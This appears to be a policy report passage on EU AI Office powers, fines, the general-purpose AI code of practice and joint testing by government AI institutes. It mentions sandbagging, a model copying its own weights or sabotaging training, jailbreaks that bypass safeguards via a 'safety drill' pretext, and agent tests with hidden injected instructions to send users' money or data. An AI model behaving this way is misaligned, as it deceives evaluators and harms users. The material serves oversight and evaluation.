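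The July 2026 regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that a provider has broken the rules. This may become the Office's most important power in an emergency, but it may also be the easiest to challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so a company could argue that creating this power required a new law rather than procedural rules.

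### What a fine could cost

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same ceiling applies whether the provider breached one of its duties, did not comply with a measure, refused access to a model, or gave a false or incomplete answer to a request for information.

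Christoph gives a lower ceiling on fines for failing to provide information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 has no such lower tier. He may have been thinking of the Act's separate fines for misleading information about AI systems. If there were a lower ceiling, a company with something to hide might withhold information and accept the smaller fine. With a single ceiling, it cannot count on the fine being smaller. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that a company can be fined for blocking an evaluation even if it has done nothing else wrong.

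For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion. That implies a yearly turnover of over €300 billion, and the calculation is simple:

0.03 × €300 billion = €9 billion

This equals about 11 days of Alphabet's turnover and is 600 times the fixed amount of €15 million, so the percentage sets the ceiling.

The fixed maximum of €15 million applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover is less than that. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it, compared with at most 3% for Alphabet. But the Commission has to keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made to the Commission or in a code of practice.

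An actual fine would probably be well below the maximum. In 2026, Google had to pay €890 million under another digital law, about a tenth of what the AI Act would allow. The AI Act's ceiling is also lower than the 6% of turnover for large online platforms and the 4% for data protection. A company that expects to earn tens of billions from a new model may fear having to withdraw it from the EU more than the fine.

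### The company's right to answer

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes. The company can also see the documents the Commission relied on, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the complete documents, provided they do not share them with the company.

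The company can then appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount as well as check whether the Commission followed the procedure. The possibility of an increase slightly discourages companies from appealing without good grounds.

The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, and a court case suspends it. These limits are normal for competition law but very long for AI, where a company could be fined for a model it stopped selling years earlier.

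These safeguards make a case slow, but they also make the result harder to dismiss. An American company that believes the Commission has unfairly singled it out can present its evidence to judges who do not answer to the Commission. An institute does not need such safeguards for its tests because its findings have no legal consequences.

### What the Digital Omnibus added

The Digital Omnibus left the Commission's powers over models almost unchanged. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026 and mainly gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems. Its main effect on the Office was to add responsibility for many finished products.

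The Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also makes the model, such as ChatGPT, and for those in very large online platforms and search engines, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including systems that the police, banks and courts provide or use in certain ways. If a national authority suspects that a system under the Office's responsibility breaks the rules, it can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must reply within four months.

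For these systems, the Office has powers beyond those in Articles 91 to 93. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy files, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if necessary. They can also order a company to preserve its data. If a company breaks the rules, the Office can charge it for the cost of the investigation.

It can also impose daily penalties to make a company cooperate. The ceiling appears to be 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Alphabet's annual turnover of €300 billion works out to about €820 million a day, so its penalty could reach about €41 million a day. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties for model providers in passing but does not set a rate.

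Oddly, the Office can inspect a company's European premises when investigating a chatbot, but the articles on general-purpose models don't give it the same right when investigating the model behind the chatbot. This may not matter much in practice, because the same company makes both and evidence about the chatbot will often be evidence about the model. Physical inspections are also of limited use when the researchers and most of the computers are in the United States.

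The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Office still has to compete for money each year. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, these new powers became applicable on 2 August 2026, the same day as the Office's powers over models.

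### What a voluntary agreement contains

An institute has no equivalent of these articles, so it has to negotiate. The American institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The institute could also suggest safety improvements, but the companies did not promise to adopt them.

MeriTalk reported that the government has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American developer of advanced models was taking part.

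The new agreements cover testing before and after release, and research on AI security. Developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions are useful for the same reason that weights are useful to the Office. If a model refuses to discuss how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a tester cannot tell whether it could give the answer. With a version that doesn't refuse, the tester can measure what information the model can provide, and then separately test how well the safeguards block it.

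Britain has relied on similar arrangements. UK AISI started from the companies' 2023 promise to give the taskforce priority access to their models. The government later signed memorandums with individual developers, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. These set out plans to cooperate but do not legally require the developers to hand over a model.

One clear advantage of voluntary access is that a developer can give an institute a model weeks before release, when it is still fairly easy to fix. Neither side has to argue about whether the model is already "on the market".

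An institute's main weakness is that the company controls the terms of access. The company can offer a model for three days instead of three weeks, or provide an API but not the weights. The institute can complain, but it cannot set a deadline or demand the access that employees have. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* forbids technical limits that would materially interfere with a proper evaluation, but an institute would have to negotiate for access without such limits.

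Neither the Office nor the institutes can publish whatever they like. The Office has to protect trade secrets, and Article 101 requires the Commission to tell the AI Board about fines "as appropriate" but does not mention telling the public. But the Omnibus requires the Office to publish its main decisions on AI systems and name the companies.

The institutes can publish research and test results, but they have to be careful with commercial secrets and with findings that would help an attacker. CAISI announced its agreements without releasing their full text, so it is hard to know how much say the companies have over what it publishes. Even if a company has no formal veto, an institute that publishes embarrassing results about it will still have to ask it for access to its next model.

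If a company refuses to cooperate, an institute cannot fine it or keep its model off the market. The government can criticise the company in public, buy from its competitors or propose a law. Those threats may be enough to persuade a company that wants government contracts. They are weaker against a company that has decided it can do without the government's goodwill, and much weaker against a foreign developer that publishes its weights. But an institute can download published weights and test the model without the developer's permission.

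In June 2026 an executive order made American companies another voluntary offer. Developers could give national security agencies early access to the models that were best at hacking, but the order did not let the government approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). On 3 August the White House said that it had finished the testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, how it would measure the models or when companies would start (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

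Security may justify keeping some tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a test it knew in advance, but it hardly justifies hiding who does the testing or what happens afterwards. It also became harder to tell who would see the results, which a company that hands over a model without safeguards would presumably want to know. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at CAISI, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to one of its offices.

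The changes to the American agreements also show how much such arrangements depend on the government of the day. CIO Dive reported that the new terms included directives from the Commerce Secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan. A law is more stable, although the EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force.

### One model, two routes

Suppose a Californian company starts training a model in January and wants to release it in the United States, Britain and the EU in June. Its engineers calculate that the training will take 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU's threshold. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can also tell CAISI and UK AISI what it is planning, and has good reason to if it wants them to find time for testing.

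In early May the company gives both institutes a nearly finished version of its model, along with one that has fewer safeguards. The British testers discover that the model will help a beginner attack a waterworks' control software if the user claims to be running a safety drill. They tell the company the same day. The company adds a filter and asks them to try again. The testers get around the filter in an afternoon, but the company decides the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the model on schedule.

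If the company continues to cooperate, the institutes can keep testing the model after its release. They can also warn the waterworks and other parts of their governments, but they cannot make the company improve the filter.

In Europe, the company has run its own tests and documented them, as the Act requires. The Office did not have to approve the release. In July, the Office's safety unit reads the company's documents and notices that they hardly mention industrial control software. Officials raise this in a technical compliance dialogue and get a vague answer. In September, the Commission sends a request for information, and the company supplies a summary without the detailed results.

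The Commission could try to fine the company for an incomplete answer. But officials would not learn from a fine how dangerous the model is, so the Office consults the AI Board and requests access. In November its experts find the same trick that worked in May. They would have known about it much sooner if the British testers had told them, but whether the testers could do so depends on what UK AISI had agreed with the company.

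At this point the company has fewer choices than it had in the spring. It can offer to fix the filter and have someone test it regularly, and the Commission can make that promise binding. If the company offers nothing, the Commission can request that it fix the filter or even withdraw the model. If the company ignores the request, the Commission can send preliminary findings, wait at least 21 days for a reply and then impose a fine, which the company can challenge in court.

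The Commission could have acted faster if it had known enough in July to order interim measures. Without them, Europeans will have used the model for at least five months before the company has to change anything. By then the company may be about to release a successor, and the binding promise will help only if the Commission made sure it also covers the new model.

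## The code of practice, 2024 to 2026

Lawmakers left it to a voluntary code of practice to specify details that Article 55 omits, such as how long a provider should test a model or how small a systemic risk has to be. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes the code as a way to make the Act's high-level duties concrete. A code is also easier to revise than a law, which matters when testing methods go out of date within a year or two.

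Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office encourages and helps others to write the code. It may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society groups, academics and other companies may support the work. The code was due by 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. Companies would probably have had less say over those rules, so they had a reason to help finish the code.

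The EU AI Act originally required the Office and the AI Board to judge together whether a code was adequate. Since the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, the Commission makes that judgement and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Because the Office is legally part of the Commission, the change mainly reduces the member states' influence. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" across the EU. That power might have been a way to hold companies to a code they had not signed.

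### What a signature is worth

The main benefit of signing is that a company does not have to invent its own way of proving it complies. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and that signatories benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about their methods. A company can opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of signing for the duties that chapter covers.

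*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission can still question a company that has signed, test its model and fine it. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for companies that follow formal European standards, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstated the benefit of signing when it described it as a presumption of conformity.

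A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would still have the same legal duties and would have to show in some other way that it meets them.

### Who wrote it

The Office launched the process in July 2024, appointed 13 independent experts to lead it, and held the opening meeting on 30 September. The experts ran four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying and assessing systemic risk, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on reducing it by technical means. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how a company should organise itself to manage it.

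The Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, before discussions with around 1,000 participants the following week, according to a Commission release reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024). Participants had until 28 November to comment on the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The second draft came out on 19 December, as the European Commission later noted, with comments due by 15 January. The chairs acknowledged that this draft was a work in progress and that they had had little time since receiving the previous comments (European Commission, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

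A third draft followed in March 2025. The chairs finished on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline and 23 days before the duties began to apply. The process had involved more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, according to the European Commission.

The Office convened the process, took part in meetings with providers, and then judged the result with the Board. These roles were awkward to combine, because rejecting the code would have meant rejecting the work of experts the Office had appointed, and the Commission would have had to write common rules in a hurry. The Board's approval is only a partial check, because the member states had also taken part in the drafting.

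The chairs and vice-chairs worked as independent experts, not on behalf of the British or American governments, but some had personal links to UK AISI. Bengio also led the international report on AI safety, whose secretariat UK AISI housed, and the vice-chair Nitarshan Rajkumar had helped to set up the institute as a government adviser. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions "international observers" without naming them. They may have included staff from the UK or US institute, but there is no public sign that either institute wrote any of the text.

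### The company's own framework

The final code has 40 measures in three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, has ten commitments and is for providers of models with systemic risk.

The first commitment is to write a safety and security framework that explains how the company assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The company must define measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards needed at each level. For hacking, it might set one level at helping a beginner use known attack methods and a higher one at finding new flaws in well-defended systems. The company must include at least one level that its model has not yet reached, and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest level reached so far.

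Several AI companies had voluntarily written such policies before the code existed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws mainly on the EU chapter, but also on elements common to the companies' earlier policies. Unlike those policies, the code requires signatories to give the Office the complete framework within five business days of approving it, and to review it at least once a year.

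A signatory also promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. The company decides what counts as acceptable, but it has to justify the decision, which gives the Office specific reasoning it can challenge.

### Four risks that nobody may skip

Every signatory has to assess four risks:

- **Weapons.** The model could help someone to cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident.
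- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyberattacks.** The model could make large, sophisticated attacks easier or more damaging.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could be used to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Bias, which UK AISI set out to test for in 2023, is not one of the four risks. Signatories must consider discrimination, threats to privacy and democracy, and many other possible harms, but they only have to analyse a risk fully if they conclude that it is systemic.

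### Testing before release

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must complete a full assessment of its systemic risks. Testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to get dangerous answers from the model, and must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. They may examine the model's internal activity and use a version with as few safeguards as possible. Samwald and colleagues considered at least 20 business days appropriate for testing most risks with most methods.

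In addition to running its own tests, the company must let qualified outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. It does not need them if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and could not find anyone suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

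The second exception is understandable given the shortage of evaluators, but it is easier to abuse than the first, because a company could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. The company would have to explain to the Office why it had no outside evaluator, so how strict the exception is depends on how the Office judges that explanation.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) measured eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies, against this requirement. The comparison is useful because it treats outside testing as a reasonable expectation of every leading developer, whether or not it has signed the code.

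Signatories promise to let outside testing continue after release by giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay a publication by more than 30 business days.

### Can a government institute be the outside evaluator?

The chapter mentions the institutes only through their international network, which it lists as one possible source of information about risks, and only if the Office has endorsed the network for this purpose. It does not name UK AISI or CAISI as evaluators.

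A government institute could still qualify as an outside evaluator. An evaluator must be financially and operationally independent of the company, free from its control, technically competent, and able to protect confidential information. UK AISI appears to meet these conditions. A company could therefore present a test by UK AISI as its outside evaluation, but it could also choose a private firm instead.

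The company also has to tell the Office whether input from outsiders, including governments, affected its decision to release the model. This could reveal that an institute had raised concerns. But the Office may not see the details, because signatories can black out parts of their reports when national security laws require it. For example, if the American government classified the results of a CAISI test, an American company might have to remove them from its report.

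### How a voluntary test became evidence

The third commitment, on analysing risks, shows what the code changed. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reported that by March 2025 UK AISI had evaluated 16 models, released a collection of tests for others to use, and tested an unreleased model with the American institute. The AI Office had not yet done any technical evaluations. The companies and institutes had agreed among themselves how an outsider could test a model before release.

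Under the code, a signatory offers this kind of testing as part of its proof that it obeys the law. The company has to report all results relevant to a systemic risk, how the testers ran and scored each test, and what access they had. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and many more if the Office asks. Random examples make it harder to show only the model's best behaviour. The Commission can demand anything the company leaves out.

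If an outside tester found that a model would write working attack code for a user posing as a teacher, a purely voluntary arrangement would let the company and the tester keep the result private. A signatory to the code would have to include the result in its report and explain why the risk was still acceptable. It would have to pass on the tester's own report only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allowed.

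### Reports to the Office

The model report contains these results. It also describes the model, its safeguards and their limits, and the reasons for releasing the model. The company also has to state what would make it change its mind. Thurnherr and colleagues compare these reports with the "safety cases" that UK AISI works on, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In both, the developer has to make an argument that somebody else can check.

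A company must normally send the Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The Office may therefore have no time to study the complete report before the public starts using the model. For its most capable models, a company must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if a new capability or a serious incident undermines the report's reasoning.

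### Security

Signatories must protect their models from theft by outsiders and by their own staff. At a minimum, they must plan for outside attackers comparable to a team of ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good equipment for attacking networks. Foreign intelligence services can have far more resources, so security that meets only this minimum would probably not stop a determined state. Signatories that expect stronger attackers must plan for them.

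The measures include encrypting the weights, limiting who can access them and running background checks on those people. Signatories also have to treat the model itself as a possible insider threat, since it might copy its own weights or sabotage training. Signatories are exempt from these measures if anyone can already download a more capable model, since a thief would gain little.

### Incident deadlines

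A signatory must send the Office a first report within a few days of learning that its model was involved in a serious incident. The deadline depends on the harm.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
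| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company then has to send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's role, so a company could avoid it by not looking for incidents. To prevent this, the code requires signatories to check sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report problems. Near misses have no separate deadline, but they can force a company to update its model report.

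### Who in the company is responsible

The eighth commitment requires companies to make specific people responsible for managing risks and others for checking their work. For instance, the person who monitors the risks should not also run research or product development, because they would have a reason to play down problems that might delay a release.

Companies still found parts of this hard to interpret. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on the measure defining these responsibilities because it needed the most clarification. The study compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist. It came out in October 2026, almost three months after the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the first companies had to interpret the measure on their own.

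### Who signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, as well as smaller companies that do not make models with systemic risk. The number of signatories is therefore less informative than which leading developers are missing from the list.

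xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta signed nothing. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list either.

Companies that do not sign must report their measures to the Office and explain why these are sufficient. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares what the company does with what the code would require. It has also warned non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about how they work.

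This makes the code less voluntary than it looks. Meta can choose a different method of testing, but it will still have to explain how that method compares with the one in the code it refused to sign. Lawyers at William Fry thought the final code left non-signatories in legal uncertainty, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. But the Commission needs some way to judge whether an alternative is good enough, and it would be odd to ignore the only detailed method it has approved.

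Christoph argued in May 2026 that more companies would have a reason to sign if the Office visibly treated signatories and non-signatories differently. If it didn't, a company that had accepted the paperwork might wonder what it had gained.

### The signatory taskforce

Since January 2026, the code's signatories have met in a taskforce to discuss how to apply it. The AI Office chairs the meetings, which are meant to help companies interpret the code consistently.

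Participants in the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' frameworks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). These clauses cover cases where a company considers going further with its own model because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The company can argue that its model adds little to the existing danger.

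There is some logic to this, since holding back one model does not protect anyone from another that is already available. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. The Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The commitment to proceed only when risks are acceptable has no explicit exception for competition, so the Office appears to have accepted slightly more flexibility than the text provides.

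Settling such questions in a taskforce of signatories has the same weakness. The companies know their models best and can point out rules that don't work in practice. But they all benefit from a lenient interpretation, and outsiders learn about it only from short summaries.

### Did the companies weaken the code?

Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act worried that the code would weaken the Act. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to follow the code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He also said he and his colleagues had secured important protections for fundamental rights and copyright.

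The drafts offer some support for the complaint. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final version had ten. It had also dropped the key performance indicators, which are measurable targets for checking progress. Article 56 calls for these only "as appropriate", so the chairs were allowed to leave them out.

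The number of commitments is weak evidence, however, because the chairs were also merging and simplifying them. The final chapter still contains outside testing, detailed reports and short incident deadlines, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would have wanted to remove. The loss of measurable targets seems more serious. Without them, the Office has to argue about whether a company's work was "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art", and well-paid lawyers can prolong that dispute.

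There is a stronger case that the code gives companies too much freedom over risks outside the main four. A company whose model might discriminate on a large scale can conclude from its own analysis that the risk is not systemic. The Office could challenge that conclusion, but only if it noticed it, because the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes harm to fundamental rights.

### Is it too much work?

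Meta, by contrast, complained that the code goes beyond the Act. The European Commission replies that the code creates no new obligations and only helps companies meet those already in the Act. This is legally correct, but it does not fully answer the objection. The code specifies 20 days of testing, a team of ten hackers and random samples of a model's answers, none of which Article 55 mentions. Once the Commission has approved a code with those details, a company that does less will have to explain why.

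To limit the work, the chapter lets small companies write less detailed reports and ask the Office for help, and it doesn't require any signatory to repeat an assessment that is still valid. The heaviest requirements apply only to the few companies that make the most capable models, and those companies can presumably afford a few weeks of testing. The burden is harder to justify for a smaller developer whose model has only just crossed the computing threshold.

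*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, an AI Frontiers article defending the chapter, points out that voluntary practice was uneven. Several companies had not published a safety framework, and many left safety tests out of the documents that accompanied their models. The article calls the code's public summaries a significant improvement. But signatories only have to publish summaries as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may see less than the article suggests.

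### Taking the companies' word for it

In November 2026 three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to develop its own ability to check those declarations, such as those about test results and the computing used in training.

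The complaint is largely fair. A signatory sets its own risk levels, chooses its evaluators and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Random samples help the Office spot a misleading summary, but they come from tests the signatory selected, so they cannot cover a danger it never tested for.

Outside evaluators are the code's best safeguard, since they can run tests that the company had not thought of. But they cannot see everything, and a company that fails to find any evaluators may release its model without them. The other safeguard is the Commission's legal power to demand documents and test models itself. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

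## Shared work in the international network, 2024 to 2026

Since November 2024, the AI Office has belonged to a network of ten governments' AI testing bodies, which also includes UK AISI and the American institute. The network gives it a source of information about models besides the companies that make them.

The plan for a network came out of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The signatories wanted to promote "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods, so that one government could use another's results. They might share information about models, monitor incidents and write evaluations together, but they would share information only "as appropriate", and the statement imposed no obligations. The Atlantic Council pointed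 out that some signatories already had agreements with each other.

The American institute chaired the members' first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Kenya had joined since the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had signed that statement but were now represented only through the EU.

### How a regulator joined a group of institutes

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as institutes and "government mandated offices", a term that covers the AI Office. It called all of them "technical organisations" that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions.

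This described the Office's safety unit fairly but left out the part of the Office that builds cases against companies. The members also promised to cooperate only "in line with our mandates", so joining did not take powers from the Office or give new ones to the other members. The statement did not cover how the Office could use information it received from them.

The members chose four priorities: research, testing, common ways to interpret tests, and helping more countries take part.

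### Three topics and their leaders

The San Francisco meeting had three tracks, on synthetic content, testing and risk assessment. Synthetic content means text, images, sound or video made by AI, and the members were particularly concerned about its use in fraud and sexual abuse material. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The money came from the United States, Australia, South Korea and several private funders, and the total seems to include only the first of South Korea's four yearly payments. Neither the EU nor Britain was listed as a funder. Australia and Canada later led the work on a shared research agenda, which the network published in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry.

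The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test. The AI Office worked with the UK to coordinate a joint statement on risk assessment, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). Risk assessment suited the Office, which had no tests of its own to present yet but had published the first draft of the code of practice six days earlier.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) is two pages long. It avoids the old disagreement over terms by listing "frontier AI systems", "dual-use foundation models" and "general-purpose AI models" side by side. It then sets out six qualities that a risk assessment should have:

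- It should be actionable, meaning that the result helps someone decide what to do about the risk.
- It should be transparent about methods and results, as far as security and trade secrets allow.
- It should be comprehensive and connect what a model can do to harm in the real world.
- It should involve many kinds of people, including experts on the risk in question and those whom it might affect.
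- Assessors should repeat it throughout a model's life, including after release.
- Other evaluators should be able to reproduce it.

On the first of these, the joint statement suggests that assessors could define in advance how much risk is tolerable and use this to decide which safeguards a model needs. A year earlier, the British government had said that its institute's evaluations were not meant to set a pass mark. The joint statement does not require one either, but it is closer to the approach of the EU, whose final code of practice makes companies define their own levels of tolerable risk.

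Members remained free to assess risks according to their own rules, so the statement gave the Office some international support for its approach without committing the US or the UK to copy it.

### The first test: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published, to find out whether different teams would get the same results. They used three public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), one on school maths, one on reading comprehension, and one that tested the model in 14 languages. The institutes knew that the maths and reading benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

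The teams' scores on the maths test differed at first. Singapore's was 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. The teams compared their code and records and found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and allowed answers of different lengths. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The gap was larger in the reading test, where the model scored 82.7 for the Americans and 73.3 for the British. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their instructions. The teams had given the model different amounts of help, so neither score was wrong. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* concluded that small differences in method can have a large effect.

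When two tests of a model produce different scores, an institute can report both and explain the difference, but the Office may have to defend one of them in court. If it accuses a company of releasing a dangerous model, the company can hire a tester who gives the model less help and gets a more reassuring result. The Office would then have to show that its own test settings were closer to what a real attacker would do.

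### The second test: safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, and the network published the results on 10 February 2025, in time for the AI summit in Paris. They tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, including Farsi, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu.

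*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, usually by no more than 10 to 15%. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In several languages, the models began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions.

Answers like that are hard to grade automatically. The network had another AI model grade the answers first, and native speakers then checked its grades. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the speakers disagreed with the model more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and almost 19% of the time in Japanese. A government that skips the human check to save money could therefore miss many grading errors.

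The exercise also covered cybersecurity. The British institute ran two sets of hacking tasks on Mistral Large, one supplied by France. Japan and South Korea translated tasks to see whether the model was worse at hacking in other languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) found that agreeing on instructions for the model beforehand had saved time compared with the first test.

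The AI Office contributed only comments. This was a missed opportunity, because the test included only two official EU languages, English and French. The results provide little evidence about whether a model's safeguards work in Polish or Greek, and no other member of the network has much reason to test them in those languages.

### The third test: agents

The network published its third exercise in July 2025, when its directors met in Vancouver. The exercise tested agents, which are models that can plan and use tools to carry out a task. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains that the members cared more about how to test agents than about the results.

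In Singapore's part, two models worked with simulated tools in nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else. In a third group, the agent could cause harm through carelessness, for example by publishing a list of messages without noticing that one contained a password.

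*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one in about 23%. In the previous exercise, where models only had to answer questions, the best results were around 99%. The models and tasks were different, so this is only a rough comparison. An agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or using a tool incorrectly, so the low scores reflect clumsy as well as dangerous behaviour.

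The AI graders did worse than before. One disagreed with people in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. They were usually too lenient. A few agents seemed to realise that they were in a simulation. One of them advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically" while inventing a false identity and applying for an American social security number.

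The AI Office had a larger role in the cybersecurity part. It ran the tests with the UK and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). This was an important step for an office that had not done any technical evaluations by March. The contributors included Simon Möller, one of the safety unit's early hires.

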